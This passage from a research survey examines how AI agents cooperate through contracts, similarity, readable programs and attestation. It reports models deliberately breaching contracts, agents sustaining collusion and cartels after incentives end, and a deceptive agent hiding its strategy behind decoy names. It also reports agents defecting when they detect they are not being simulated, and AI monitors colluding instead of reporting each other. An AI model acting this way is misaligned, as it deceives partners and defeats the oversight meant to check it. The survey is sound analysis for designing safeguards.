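| Payments for particular squares, in ordinary language | 75% | 57% |
| A share of the points for finishing, written as code | 78% | 62% |

The ordinary-language contracts did worst on boards that neither agent could finish alone. Both agents finished 46% of the time with these contracts, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the coded version. The terms were about equally good in both versions, covering about 1.3 of the two squares each agent needed help with. Agents with coded contracts usually arranged the rest during the game, but those with ordinary-language contracts proposed half as many extra deals. When they refused one, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, which suggests they treated it as complete.

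On 40 of the boards, one agent could finish alone and the other could not. Suppose the weaker agent needs a single chip. If the stronger agent gives it that chip, the stronger agent's score falls from 70 to 65 and the weaker agent's rises from 0 to 75. If the weaker agent transferred between 5 and 75 points in return, both would do better than playing alone. Yet even with contracts that allowed agents to transfer points, both benefited on only 10% of these boards. Contracts for particular squares raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% but brought the stronger agent no significant gain, so the stronger agent's operator would have had little reason to sign.

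Other deals heavily favoured one side. In 39% of the point-sharing contracts on unequal boards, only one agent received anything from the other. When copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's position, the stronger one gained a net 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they could not. An agent that reveals how much it needs a deal may therefore give up more to get it.

### Who enforces the contract

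In that game, software carried out the coded contracts, and an agent that could not make a promised payment scored zero. For contracts in ordinary language, another language model read the negotiation and decided whether each move fell under the agreement. It approved 1,155 moves, 3 of them wrongly. This is a low error rate, but the moves were simple and the agents were not trying to deceive that model. A commercial dispute over whether goods were "of acceptable quality" would be harder to judge.

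Agents behave very differently when nobody enforces their contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) simulated an 11-week catering contract in which a customer pays and a supplier delivers in alternate weeks. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played against a program that kept the contract for as long as its partner did. The models broke the contract without provocation in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

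GPT-5.6 Sol, the worst customer, typically waited for the last delivery and then withheld the final payment, a weakness of any arrangement with a known end date. Making contracts easier to fulfil did not help, and a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

Telling the agents not to break contracts first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, cut breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Suppliers given both instructions earned much less than the program that kept its contracts. Instructions worked better here than against price-fixing. But a supplier cannot see whether the customer's operator gave them, and that operator profits by leaving them out. A platform could remove the customer's incentive to break the contract by holding its final payment before the last delivery.

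Enforcing a contract would not fix bad terms. In one very uncertain version of the market, only three of the nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that on average benefited both sides. The agents rarely included terms for foreseeable problems, such as spoiled ingredients.

### Cooperation from similarity

Agents that run on the same model might cooperate without payments or threats, because each can expect the other to reach the same decision. Suppose both plan to cooperate and A considers defecting. If B would change its mind in the same way with probability b, A expects

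1 × b + 5 × (1 − b) = 5 − 4b

from defecting. This is no more than the 3 points from cooperating when b is at least 0.5.

Philosophers dispute this reasoning. It holds under evidential decision theory, because A's choice is evidence about what B will do, but not under causal decision theory, because A's choice does not affect B's and A gains by defecting whatever B does.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) tested nine language models in a Prisoner's Dilemma that also has a threshold of 50%. Each model was told how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, always cooperated at 100%, and completed the switch to cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and never above that. The older GPT-4o chose largely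 at random at every similarity level.

The experimenters then told five of the models where the score came from. Some scores supposedly measured agreement on moral dilemmas or personality tests, while others came from random dice rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude responded to the random scores much as they did to the meaningful ones. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated the random scores as meaningless, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

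This makes the mechanism easy to abuse. Someone could show a trusting agent a fabricated score of 90% and then defect, leaving the agent with nothing. The models were also poor judges of similarity. When they read each other's answers to very hard academic questions, they rated one another as highly similar and often cooperated, even though most of their answers differed.

When similarity scores were based on real answers to moral or personality questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. Kundu and colleagues rank this just above mediation in CoopEval, although their figure comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone and CoopEval's is an average over four games. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts all scored higher, though with somewhat different models. Similarity scores also worked much less well with three players.

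### What a platform has to provide

The choice of mechanism often depends on what the platform can observe and enforce.

| Mechanism | What the platform needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Stable identities, quick and accurate reports of each move, and no known last round | A defector leaves and returns under a new name |
| Reputation | Identities that are costly to replace, and a shared record that gives the context of each defection | Every later partner sees a false report, or misreads a true one |
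| Mediation | A service that all agents trust and that can act for them | Whoever controls the service can change its plan |
| Contracts | Evidence of what each agent did, a way to settle disputes, and the power to collect payment | The defector has no money, or nobody can find its operator |
| Similarity | Evidence that these particular agents decide alike in this kind of situation | The score is false or irrelevant |

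The battery's users could make a contract work fairly easily, because a meter records every draw and each company could pay a deposit in advance. Agents that don't know each other and meet only once on the open internet have neither a shared record nor a deposit. They might instead read each other's programs, though that has its own difficulties.

### When the same mechanism supports a cartel

The CoopEval theorem applies to any outcome that all the players prefer to an equilibrium, regardless of how it affects anyone else. If two sellers both prefer high prices to competition, all four mechanisms can keep prices high.

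In the vending machine simulation, the seller that undercut the agreed minimum price by a cent stood to earn 64 cents per customer instead of an average of 22. An enforceable fine of more than 42 cents per customer would have removed its reason to cheat and made the cartel stable. Tewolde and colleagues and Kundu and colleagues both warn that agents could use their mechanisms to collude.

A test for this should measure the effects on outsiders. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) cites a definition of collusion by Foxabbott and others that depends on the payoffs people and agents receive, regardless of what the agents intended. To apply this definition, a tester could run the same agents with and without the mechanism and record the payoffs of everyone affected.

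For example, a contract might raise two agents' combined payoff from 2 to 6. If the agents share a battery and other customers on the grid lose nothing, the contract has worked as intended. But if the agents are sellers and their buyers lose 5, it has helped them form a cartel. The buyers lose more than the sellers gain because some of them stop buying. The test should let agents write their own terms, because a fixed, harmless contract would not show whether they would use contracts to fix prices.

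The tester should also switch the mechanism off again, because collusion may continue without the incentive that started it. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents checked each other's code under a rule that they could accept work only after seeing its complete log. The logs were too long to send, so agents that followed the rule had to reject everything, but the reward usually favoured acceptance. Once a pair had twice accepted each other's work anyway, Cahyono saved the pair's history and continued from it with one condition changed. The table shows how often both agents still broke the rule.

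| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Fine of 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Fine of 10 points, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fine's weak effect is consistent with contract theory, which requires a penalty larger than the gain from breaking the rule. Correctly accepting good work earned 10 points, so the fine only cancelled that gain.

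Replacing one member of a pair did not solve the problem either. While the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 43 of 60 runs when the newcomer used the same model, and in 69 of 90 when it used a different one. Letting the agents send complete logs worked much better. The agents then read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

These agents were ignoring a rule that made their task impossible, which is less serious than fixing prices. Sellers might be more or less willing to give up a profitable cartel than these agents were to stop breaking the rule. Cahyono also tested the method in two simulated markets, but new agents there did not compete reliably from the start, so the experiment could not distinguish lasting collusion from habit.

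## Checking a commitment by reading or simulating the other agent

Agents that will never meet again cannot rely on retaliation, or on a contract if there is no court or deposit to back it. They may still be able to cooperate if each can inspect the rule the other will use to decide. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains by switching to defection because its partner's move stays the same. If the partner can read the agent's rule first, it can respond to the switch before either acts, which makes a cooperator much harder to exploit, even in a single meeting.

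Game theorists model this kind of checking as a program game. Each operator submits a program, each program receives the other's source code, and each then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither operator can gain by replacing only its own program. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and its fuller formal treatment to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004.

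### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both operators sharing the battery submit this program, each gets 3. If A's operator submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1, so neither operator gains by switching.

Similar programs can support many other outcomes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) reports Tennenholtz's proof that a version of the folk theorem for repeated games also holds for program games. As in repeated games, some of the stable outcomes favor one player over another, and some harm outsiders. For example, two sellers could harm buyers by each publishing a program that charges a high price only if the rival's program is identical.

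This approach is weak because it compares the programs' text and ignores what they do. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Caspar Oesterheld gives an extra space as another example in episode 49 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026). Operators could agree on the exact text beforehand, but this is hard if they write their programs separately and for complicated tasks. A program could also carry a list of acceptable partners, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that someone would still have to examine every program on the list in advance.

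### Cooperating when a proof exists

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for the proof in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of deduction. If the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two versions of FairBot can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, because the proof is about what the programs do.

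It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. It applies to formal systems that include basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. For two FairBots, A and B, the argument runs as follows:

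1. If there is a proof that A cooperates, B finds it and cooperates.
2. If there is a proof that B cooperates, A finds it and cooperates.
3. A proof that both cooperate also proves that each one does. So if "both cooperate" is provable, both do cooperate.
4. The formal system can derive step 3 from the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "both cooperate".
6. Each program finds this proof and cooperates.

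There is no matching argument for mutual defection, because a FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof and never needs a proof of defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this default matters by studying a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. The proof is the same as the one that two FairBots cooperate, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Against a FairBot with the same limit on its search, the program cooperates and the FairBot defects.

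FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. An operator that sees it cooperate with sophisticated partners should not assume that it will cooperate with a naive one.

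A real program cannot search for proofs forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues confirmed this result and the outcomes of many other pairings with Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. But they derived the programs' behavior mathematically instead of running them, because a complete search would take an impractical amount of computation. Barasz and colleagues had already warned about this problem, and about their own assumption that the programs exchange code with perfect reliability.

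### Simulating the other program

An agent could avoid proofs by running the other program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, A runs B, which runs A, and so on without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids this loop with a small amount of randomness. It cooperates with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action.

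When two copies meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain. The probability that the chain continues beyond n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average number of runs, counting the first, is

1/ε = 1/0.05 = 20

when ε is 0.05. About 0.6% of decisions take more than 100 runs.

The last run in the chain cooperates outright. The run that started it makes the same move, as does each earlier run, so two copies of the program always cooperate. The argument does not depend on how the code is worded. For programs that never finish, Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests substituting a default action, such as defection.

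Now suppose the partner always defects. Oesterheld's program still cooperates with probability ε, so the defector earns

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

An agent that always defects gets a payoff of 1 + 4ε, which is 1.2 when ε is 0.05. It would get 3 by cooperating, so always defecting is unprofitable as long as 1 + 4ε ≤ 3, which means ε must be at most 0.5.

A partner that defects only some of the time makes the limit stricter. If ε is 0.5 and the partner cooperates on a coin toss, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The partner then earns 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 when it cooperates and 5 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 4 when it defects, an average of 3.125. For a partner that cooperates with probability p, the average is

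1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

With these payoffs, full cooperation (p = 1) is the partner's best choice only if ε is at most 1/3. A value of 0.05 is well within this limit.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with its outright cooperation corresponding to tit-for-tat's first move. The probability 1 − ε corresponds to δ, the chance of another night in the battery example. An ε of at most 1/3 therefore corresponds to a δ of at least 2/3, the minimum tit-for-tat needs to deter a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating.

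Against a partner that always defects, a program that uses simulation earns 0.95 on average, while one that uses proof earns 1. Simulation also works badly with more than two players. A program that simulates two partners starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new runs on average, and each of those does the same, so the tenth level would contain about 600 runs. Simulating one partner at random avoids this growth, but the program may then be unable to determine whom to punish, since a partner that defects in the simulation may itself be punishing the third player.

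Cooper and colleagues' solution is to have all the programs read the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels deep the simulation goes. Each nested run starts further along the list and so has fewer levels left. Simulation can then support any achievable outcome that gives every player more than it could guarantee itself. They prove that without the shared list, simulation cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact-copy approach can.

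### Open-source tournaments

Programmers have tried these ideas in competitions, with discouraging early results. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played randomly. The organisers of a 2014 tournament therefore gave entrants a built-in, protected way to simulate their opponents.

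Oesterheld recalls an early tournament, from around 2014, in which many programs simply searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained such words but defected anyway. A search for words is easy to fool because a program can include them and still defect.

Filan describes a later contest on the prediction market Manifold that limited program length and running time. Simple text checks were still better than nothing for entrants who could not write anything cleverer. Each entrant could submit up to three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit two helpers that cooperated with one's main program and defected against everyone else, then bet on the main program. Whoever runs a platform that lets agents read one another's code therefore also needs to know which agents share an operator.

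### Language models that read and write programs

Language models can now do some of the analysis that defeated the 2013 entrants. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% with nearly all names replaced by meaningless ones. It was therefore following the logic of the code and did not depend on labels. But even at 88% it misjudged about 29 strategies, and the programmers who wrote the strategies were not trying to mislead a reader.

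The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. Each pair wrote and revised programs ten times, and each agent saw its opponent's previous version before each revision. The programs could also read the opponent's current code while playing. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped.

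The deceptive agents took some points from the cooperative ones but did not substantially outscore their opponents. All three types did best when paired with cooperative agents. In a simulation where more successful types became more common, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their scores took over.

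These matches are limited evidence for program equilibrium because each lasted ten rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so retaliation could support cooperation without the programs reading each other's code. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first version and much less later, as the agents moved towards simple variants of tit-for-tat. The same problem affects a smaller experiment in which DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that cooperate with similar programs. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves without agreeing on any text beforehand, but the prompt also suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback. A single-round version would show more clearly what reading the code adds.

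Readable code can still mislead. In its notes, one deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and to hide this behind ordinary function names and a decoy function that looked like a simpler strategy. The program it delivered kept the ordinary names but left out the decoy. A careful reader could still find the prediction step, but a check that relied on names and comments would probably miss it.

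### Strategies in ordinary language

Glass replaces programs with short documents in ordinary language. In the August 2026 game, one player receives 60 units and either splits them equally with a second player or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the first player's document requires. Each of the nine strategies played against every strategy, including itself, in both roles. The table shows five of the nine strategies.

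| Strategy | Shared with (of 9) | Received a share from (of 9) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share if the other would share with me | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Share only with cooperators that are not overly generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Agents with conditional strategies did best because the others could see the benefit of sharing with them. But two conditionally cooperative agents can still end up in conflict. Agents using the second and third strategies in the table took from each other because those strategies differ in how they treat an agent that always shares.

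The scoring favored cooperation. Each additional unit was worth less to a player, so sharing lowered the giver's score by 0.68 points and raised the recipient's by 3.43. If every unit were worth the same to a player, as money roughly is to a large company, splitting 60 units would create no joint gain. Only one of the nine strategies always took. The judge also carried out each document as written, so no player could publish one rule and follow another.

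"Share if the other would share with me" has the same circularity as FairBot. When two documents with this rule are paired, both sharing and both taking are consistent with the text. Claude Opus 4.6, the judge, chose sharing, and Glass attributes this choice to the evident intention of the document's author. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the judge on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. This agreement is reassuring about clearly written documents, but operators would still need to agree on a judge in advance because the text alone does not determine the answer.

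### Why neural networks are harder to check

Most of an AI agent's behaviour comes from a neural network, whose weights are billions of numbers adjusted in training. Nobody can read them as a list of rules. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large network. Comparing weights would show whether two agents use the same model, but agents with identical weights may still act differently because their operators give them different instructions.

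An agent can simulate another without anyone understanding the other's weights, but it needs a working copy of the other agent. Operators have commercial and security reasons to keep their weights private, and may let others do no more than send questions to the model. Each agent would also need to simulate the other's simulation of itself, so both operators would have to share their complete systems.

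A working copy of the model would not be enough either, because a language-model agent's choice also depends on its instructions, its memory, the messages it has received and some randomness. A simulation that leaves out part of this context, such as the operator's private instructions, may predict the wrong action. For example, removing the story around a game reversed Claude Opus 4.5's behaviour.

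The agent may also act differently if it suspects a simulation. In Cooper and colleagues' design, the simulated programs cannot tell that they are in one. Language models sometimes can, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did in its simulated vending business. Suppose an agent always defects in real meetings, but recognises a simulation with probability d and then cooperates. Oesterheld's program would cooperate with it with probability ε + (1 − ε)d, so the agent would earn

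1 + 4[ε + (1 − ε)d].

With ε = 0.05, this exceeds 3 once d is above 0.47. An agent that spots about half of its simulations could therefore profit from always defecting in reality.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result. If both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. They give the example of testing an agent only from the outside, which deters defection only if the agent cannot distinguish test inputs from real ones.

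### Committing to something smaller

Operators can avoid many of these problems by having a small published program, rather than the language model, make the important decision. Oesterheld describes a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide how much to donate to others. The battery's users could let their language models negotiate and forecast demand but have a short program alone set each night's draw. Each operator could then read or simulate the other's program without seeing any model weights.

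Committing an agent through a published program works best for narrow decisions with few possible actions. The commitment covers only the decisions the program controls, so an agent that keeps its promise about a battery could still overload a shared network. The program's author also has to anticipate the situations that will arise. The other operator needs separate proof that the published program is the one running.

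Agents could instead publish their instructions. Cooper and colleagues suggest treating prompts as the programs and a language model as the machine that runs them. If both operators use the same public model, neither has to reveal secret weights. Each operator would still have to show that its agent has no other instructions, and small changes in wording could alter the result.

Complete transparency may also be unnecessary. Duclaux and colleagues ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight simple programs that received only partial information about one another. Transparency ranged from 0, where a program learned nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it learned exactly which program it faced. In one series, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident of facing a suitable partner. At a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became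 an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The threshold depends on these eight programs, so it is weak evidence of how much two companies would need to disclose. Duclaux and colleagues hope that tools for interpreting neural networks will eventually provide such partial information about real models.

In the intended application, however, this cooperation is collusion between AI systems that are supposed to report each other's misbehaviour. Letting them inspect each other could make the collusion stable. A designer who wants agents to check one another may therefore need to limit what the agents can learn about each other, while giving human auditors full access.

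## Proving which agent is running and under what restrictions

A published program restrains an agent only if the agent's operator runs that program. Suppose two rival companies, A and B, pay for the upkeep of their shared battery from a joint account controlled by A's payment agent. A promises that the agent uses a stated language model, and that a short published program blocks any payment over $10,000 or to a supplier outside an agreed list. B has money in the account but no access to A's computers, so it needs hard-to-fake evidence that A is keeping both promises.

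### Who answers for the agent

If money goes missing, B must know whom to pursue. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes identity binding, which means establishing the identity of a person or company and linking it to a particular agent or its actions, much as number plates link cars to their owners. An intermediary could keep the name private and release it only for legal action. Binding also makes it harder for one operator to pose as many, for example to sway an online vote.

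A credential must identify the individual running copy of an agent, since two copies of one model can have different users, tools and instructions. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things that a credential can identify: the trained model, the agent as configured with instructions and tools, the process running on a particular machine, and the authority that a person or company has delegated. According to figures the paper cites, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys, so their records may not show which agent made a payment.

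A delegation record sets out what the agent may do. A's finance director might sign one that names the agent, the $10,000 limit, the approved suppliers and an expiry date. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the other party check the signature, the expiry date, whether the requested action falls within the permission, and whether the owner has withdrawn that permission. If the payment agent hands work to a helper, the helper's permissions must be narrower than the payment agent's. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access online, handles one delegation step well, but that no deployed standard verifies a longer chain.

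Even perfect records don't prove which model an agent is running, because a signature shows only that the signer holds the right key. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model.

### How attestation works

Attestation addresses this gap with evidence from the hardware. For the payment agent, it would work as follows:

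1. A loads the published program into a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system.
2. The hardware measures the program by computing its hash, a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of the program gives a different hash.
3. When the agent acts, the program requests a statement containing this measurement and a second hash, which covers the request and the agent's response.
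4. The hardware signs the statement with a key that A cannot read. Certificates link the key to the chip's manufacturer or to the cloud company that runs the machine.
5. B checks the signature and the certificates. It then computes the hash of the published program itself and compares the result with the measurement, and does the same for the request and response.

The measurement will not match if A has deleted the payment limit, and the second hash will not match if A has altered the response. B should also include a fresh random number in its request so that A cannot reuse an old statement.

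When every check passes, B has evidence that A launched the approved software on genuine protected hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware's design, trust in its maker, and whether the verifier's list of approved measurements is current.

B has to revise that list after every update, because even a harmless correction changes the hash. B examines the new version, adds its measurement and deletes the old one. If B forgets to delete the old measurement, A can return to a version with a known flaw and still pass.

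The published program is also only part of the agent. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that covers the model and every tool. If any of them changes, the certificate stops working until a person or organisation approves the new set. New conversations and memories do not affect it. If a tool's code is secret, the certificate covers only the tool's public description, so the supplier could change the code without invalidating the certificate. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), tested in simulation, compares the model, the tools and a hash of the instructions with approved versions before each run. It does not recheck agents that the request reaches later.

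Repeating the whole process for each agent would be slow. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) found that an agent with its own protected virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start. Their system, Omega, runs many agents inside one such machine. It measures the fixed parts once and remeasures only the parts that change.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of attestation built for operators who want to keep their agents secret. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's responses or actions and blocks those that break its rules. Users of a remote agent normally have to trust the developer's claim that a guardrail is running.

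In this system, the developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles everything entering and leaving the agent. The hardware measures the wrapper before the developer loads the private agent into it as secret input, so the measurement covers the guardrail but not the agent. B could confirm that the payment limit was in force but would learn nothing about A's instructions.

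Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's protected cloud machines. The agent used GPT-5.1 for reasoning, which ran outside the protected area. One guardrail, Llama Guard 3, screened for unsafe content, and another, Loki, checked factual claims against web search results.

The researchers then tampered with the system. Verification failed, as it should, in all 10 trials in which they changed the guardrail's code, all 100 in which they changed the signed statement, and all 100 in which they changed the agent's response. These trials did not include attacks on the hardware.

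The guardrails and the agent were 25% to 38% slower inside the protected area. Producing a statement took about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary machine able to run the agent, mainly because the protected area needs much more memory. The difference is about $130 a month, which is small for a company's payment system.

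Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising a valid proof as a proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes. In the team's tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Loki caught 81% of false claims. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail and practise getting harmful responses past it, so an agent giving financial news, for example, could show a valid proof alongside misleading advice.

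The wrapper can have flaws too. If the private agent can run commands inside the protected area, it may be able to switch the guardrail off. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the secret part to text instructions. They also recommend that users demand guardrails tested by the wider community, since most users cannot judge the code themselves.

A payment limit avoids the first of these problems, because comparing two numbers is much more reliable than classifying text. But the limit must match what B cares about. A program that checks each payment separately would allow five payments of $10,000 to the same supplier in an hour, so the rules also need to limit the daily total.

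### Re-running the model

Without special hardware, B can check A's claim about which model it runs by repeating some of A's work. A records each input and the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. B or an auditor then runs the stated model with the same input and seed and compares the results with A's.

This method can detect small substitutions, such as when an operator saves money by storing a model's weights less precisely, a common practice. *DiFR* (2025) distinguished the output of a model with weights cut to four bits from the original model's output almost perfectly, using no more than 300 tokens (words or parts of words).

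Some services are too inconsistent for this check. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers by measuring how closely repeated outputs matched, character by character. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 out of 1, while Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169, close to the 0.114 average for outputs from different providers. A mismatch from Kimi would therefore be poor evidence of cheating. The verifier also needs access to the model and an accurate record of the input, so Zhou has the sender sign each input.

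The earlier calculation for a clean test record also applies here. If 50 randomly chosen responses all match, B can be 99% confident that no more than about 9% of responses would fail the check. After 200 matches, the limit is 2.3%. Random checks are useful for detecting a cheap model that A substitutes routinely, but weak at detecting a single fraud. If A swaps the model for one payment in 10,000, checking 50 of them at random has a 0.5% chance of including that payment, so B would do better to re-run the response behind every large payment.

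### Cryptographic proofs and signed records

A cryptographic proof of computation removes the need for protected hardware or for rerunning the model. The operator first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds it to a specific set of model weights. With each response, the operator supplies a proof that those weights produced the output from the given input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. Checking the proof is usually quick, but producing it takes far more computation than running the model.

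Zhou puts the delay at about 120 seconds per interaction, citing the system that Lin and colleagues built. On an Apple M1 computer, Lin and colleagues measured 15 seconds to prove the owner's biometric check, 31 seconds for the agent's configuration and 38 to 40 seconds for each turn of work, so a session with two turns would take about 124 seconds. But the proof covers only the agent's own program, and the language model runs elsewhere, so the 120-second figure is a poor guide to how long it would take to prove what a language model computed.

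The time needed to prove a language model's computation has fallen quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the earlier system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 32-billion-parameter model's work on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which Solberg describes as handling a 400-billion-parameter model while hiding its weights. FlashProve proves about 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times ordinary inference.

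FlashProve checks one token per proof by default, and it does not detect whether someone has cut the reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops. Both replace the model's usual arithmetic, whose rounding can vary between machines, with exact whole-number calculations. Solberg's version of the model gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, so A would have to deploy that version for the proof to apply.

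Faster checks give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that reveals only a sample of the model's internal values. The check takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter model, but it relies on different models having internal values that can be told apart.

Many operators rent their model from another company and cannot prove what computation it ran, but they can prove what passed between the agent and the service. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses a notarised transcript of the encrypted connection to show what the agent sent and received, so the company hosting the agent cannot forge either. The researchers used the method in a trading agent that produces a proof for each decision. The method assumes the outside service is honest,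 and it does not stop the host from hiding results. For example, A could run its agent five times on one invoice and release only the answer it liked, with a valid proof.

| Method | What the evidence covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation, Jin and colleagues | The guardrail ran on this request and response | 25–38% slower, plus about 0.1 seconds |
| Re-running, Zhou | The stated model gives matching output on sampled requests | One extra run per response checked |
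| Proof of the agent's program, Lin and colleagues | The agent's own code and settings | 38–40 seconds per turn, after 46 seconds of setup |
| Proof of the model, Solberg | The whole reply came from the committed model | 41–50 times the running time; 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |
| Notarised transcript, Grigor and colleagues | Messages between the agent and an outside service | Usually under three times the normal delay |

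The overheads come from different machines and tasks, so they allow only a rough comparison. For the joint account, attesting the payment limit prevents a forbidden payment with the least overhead, and re-running large decisions would help check the claim about the model. A signed receipt from the bank also shows where the money went, whichever model made the decision. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) favours such receipts for everyday agents, because a model's output can pass a cryptographic check of the computation and still be false.

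### What a valid proof leaves open

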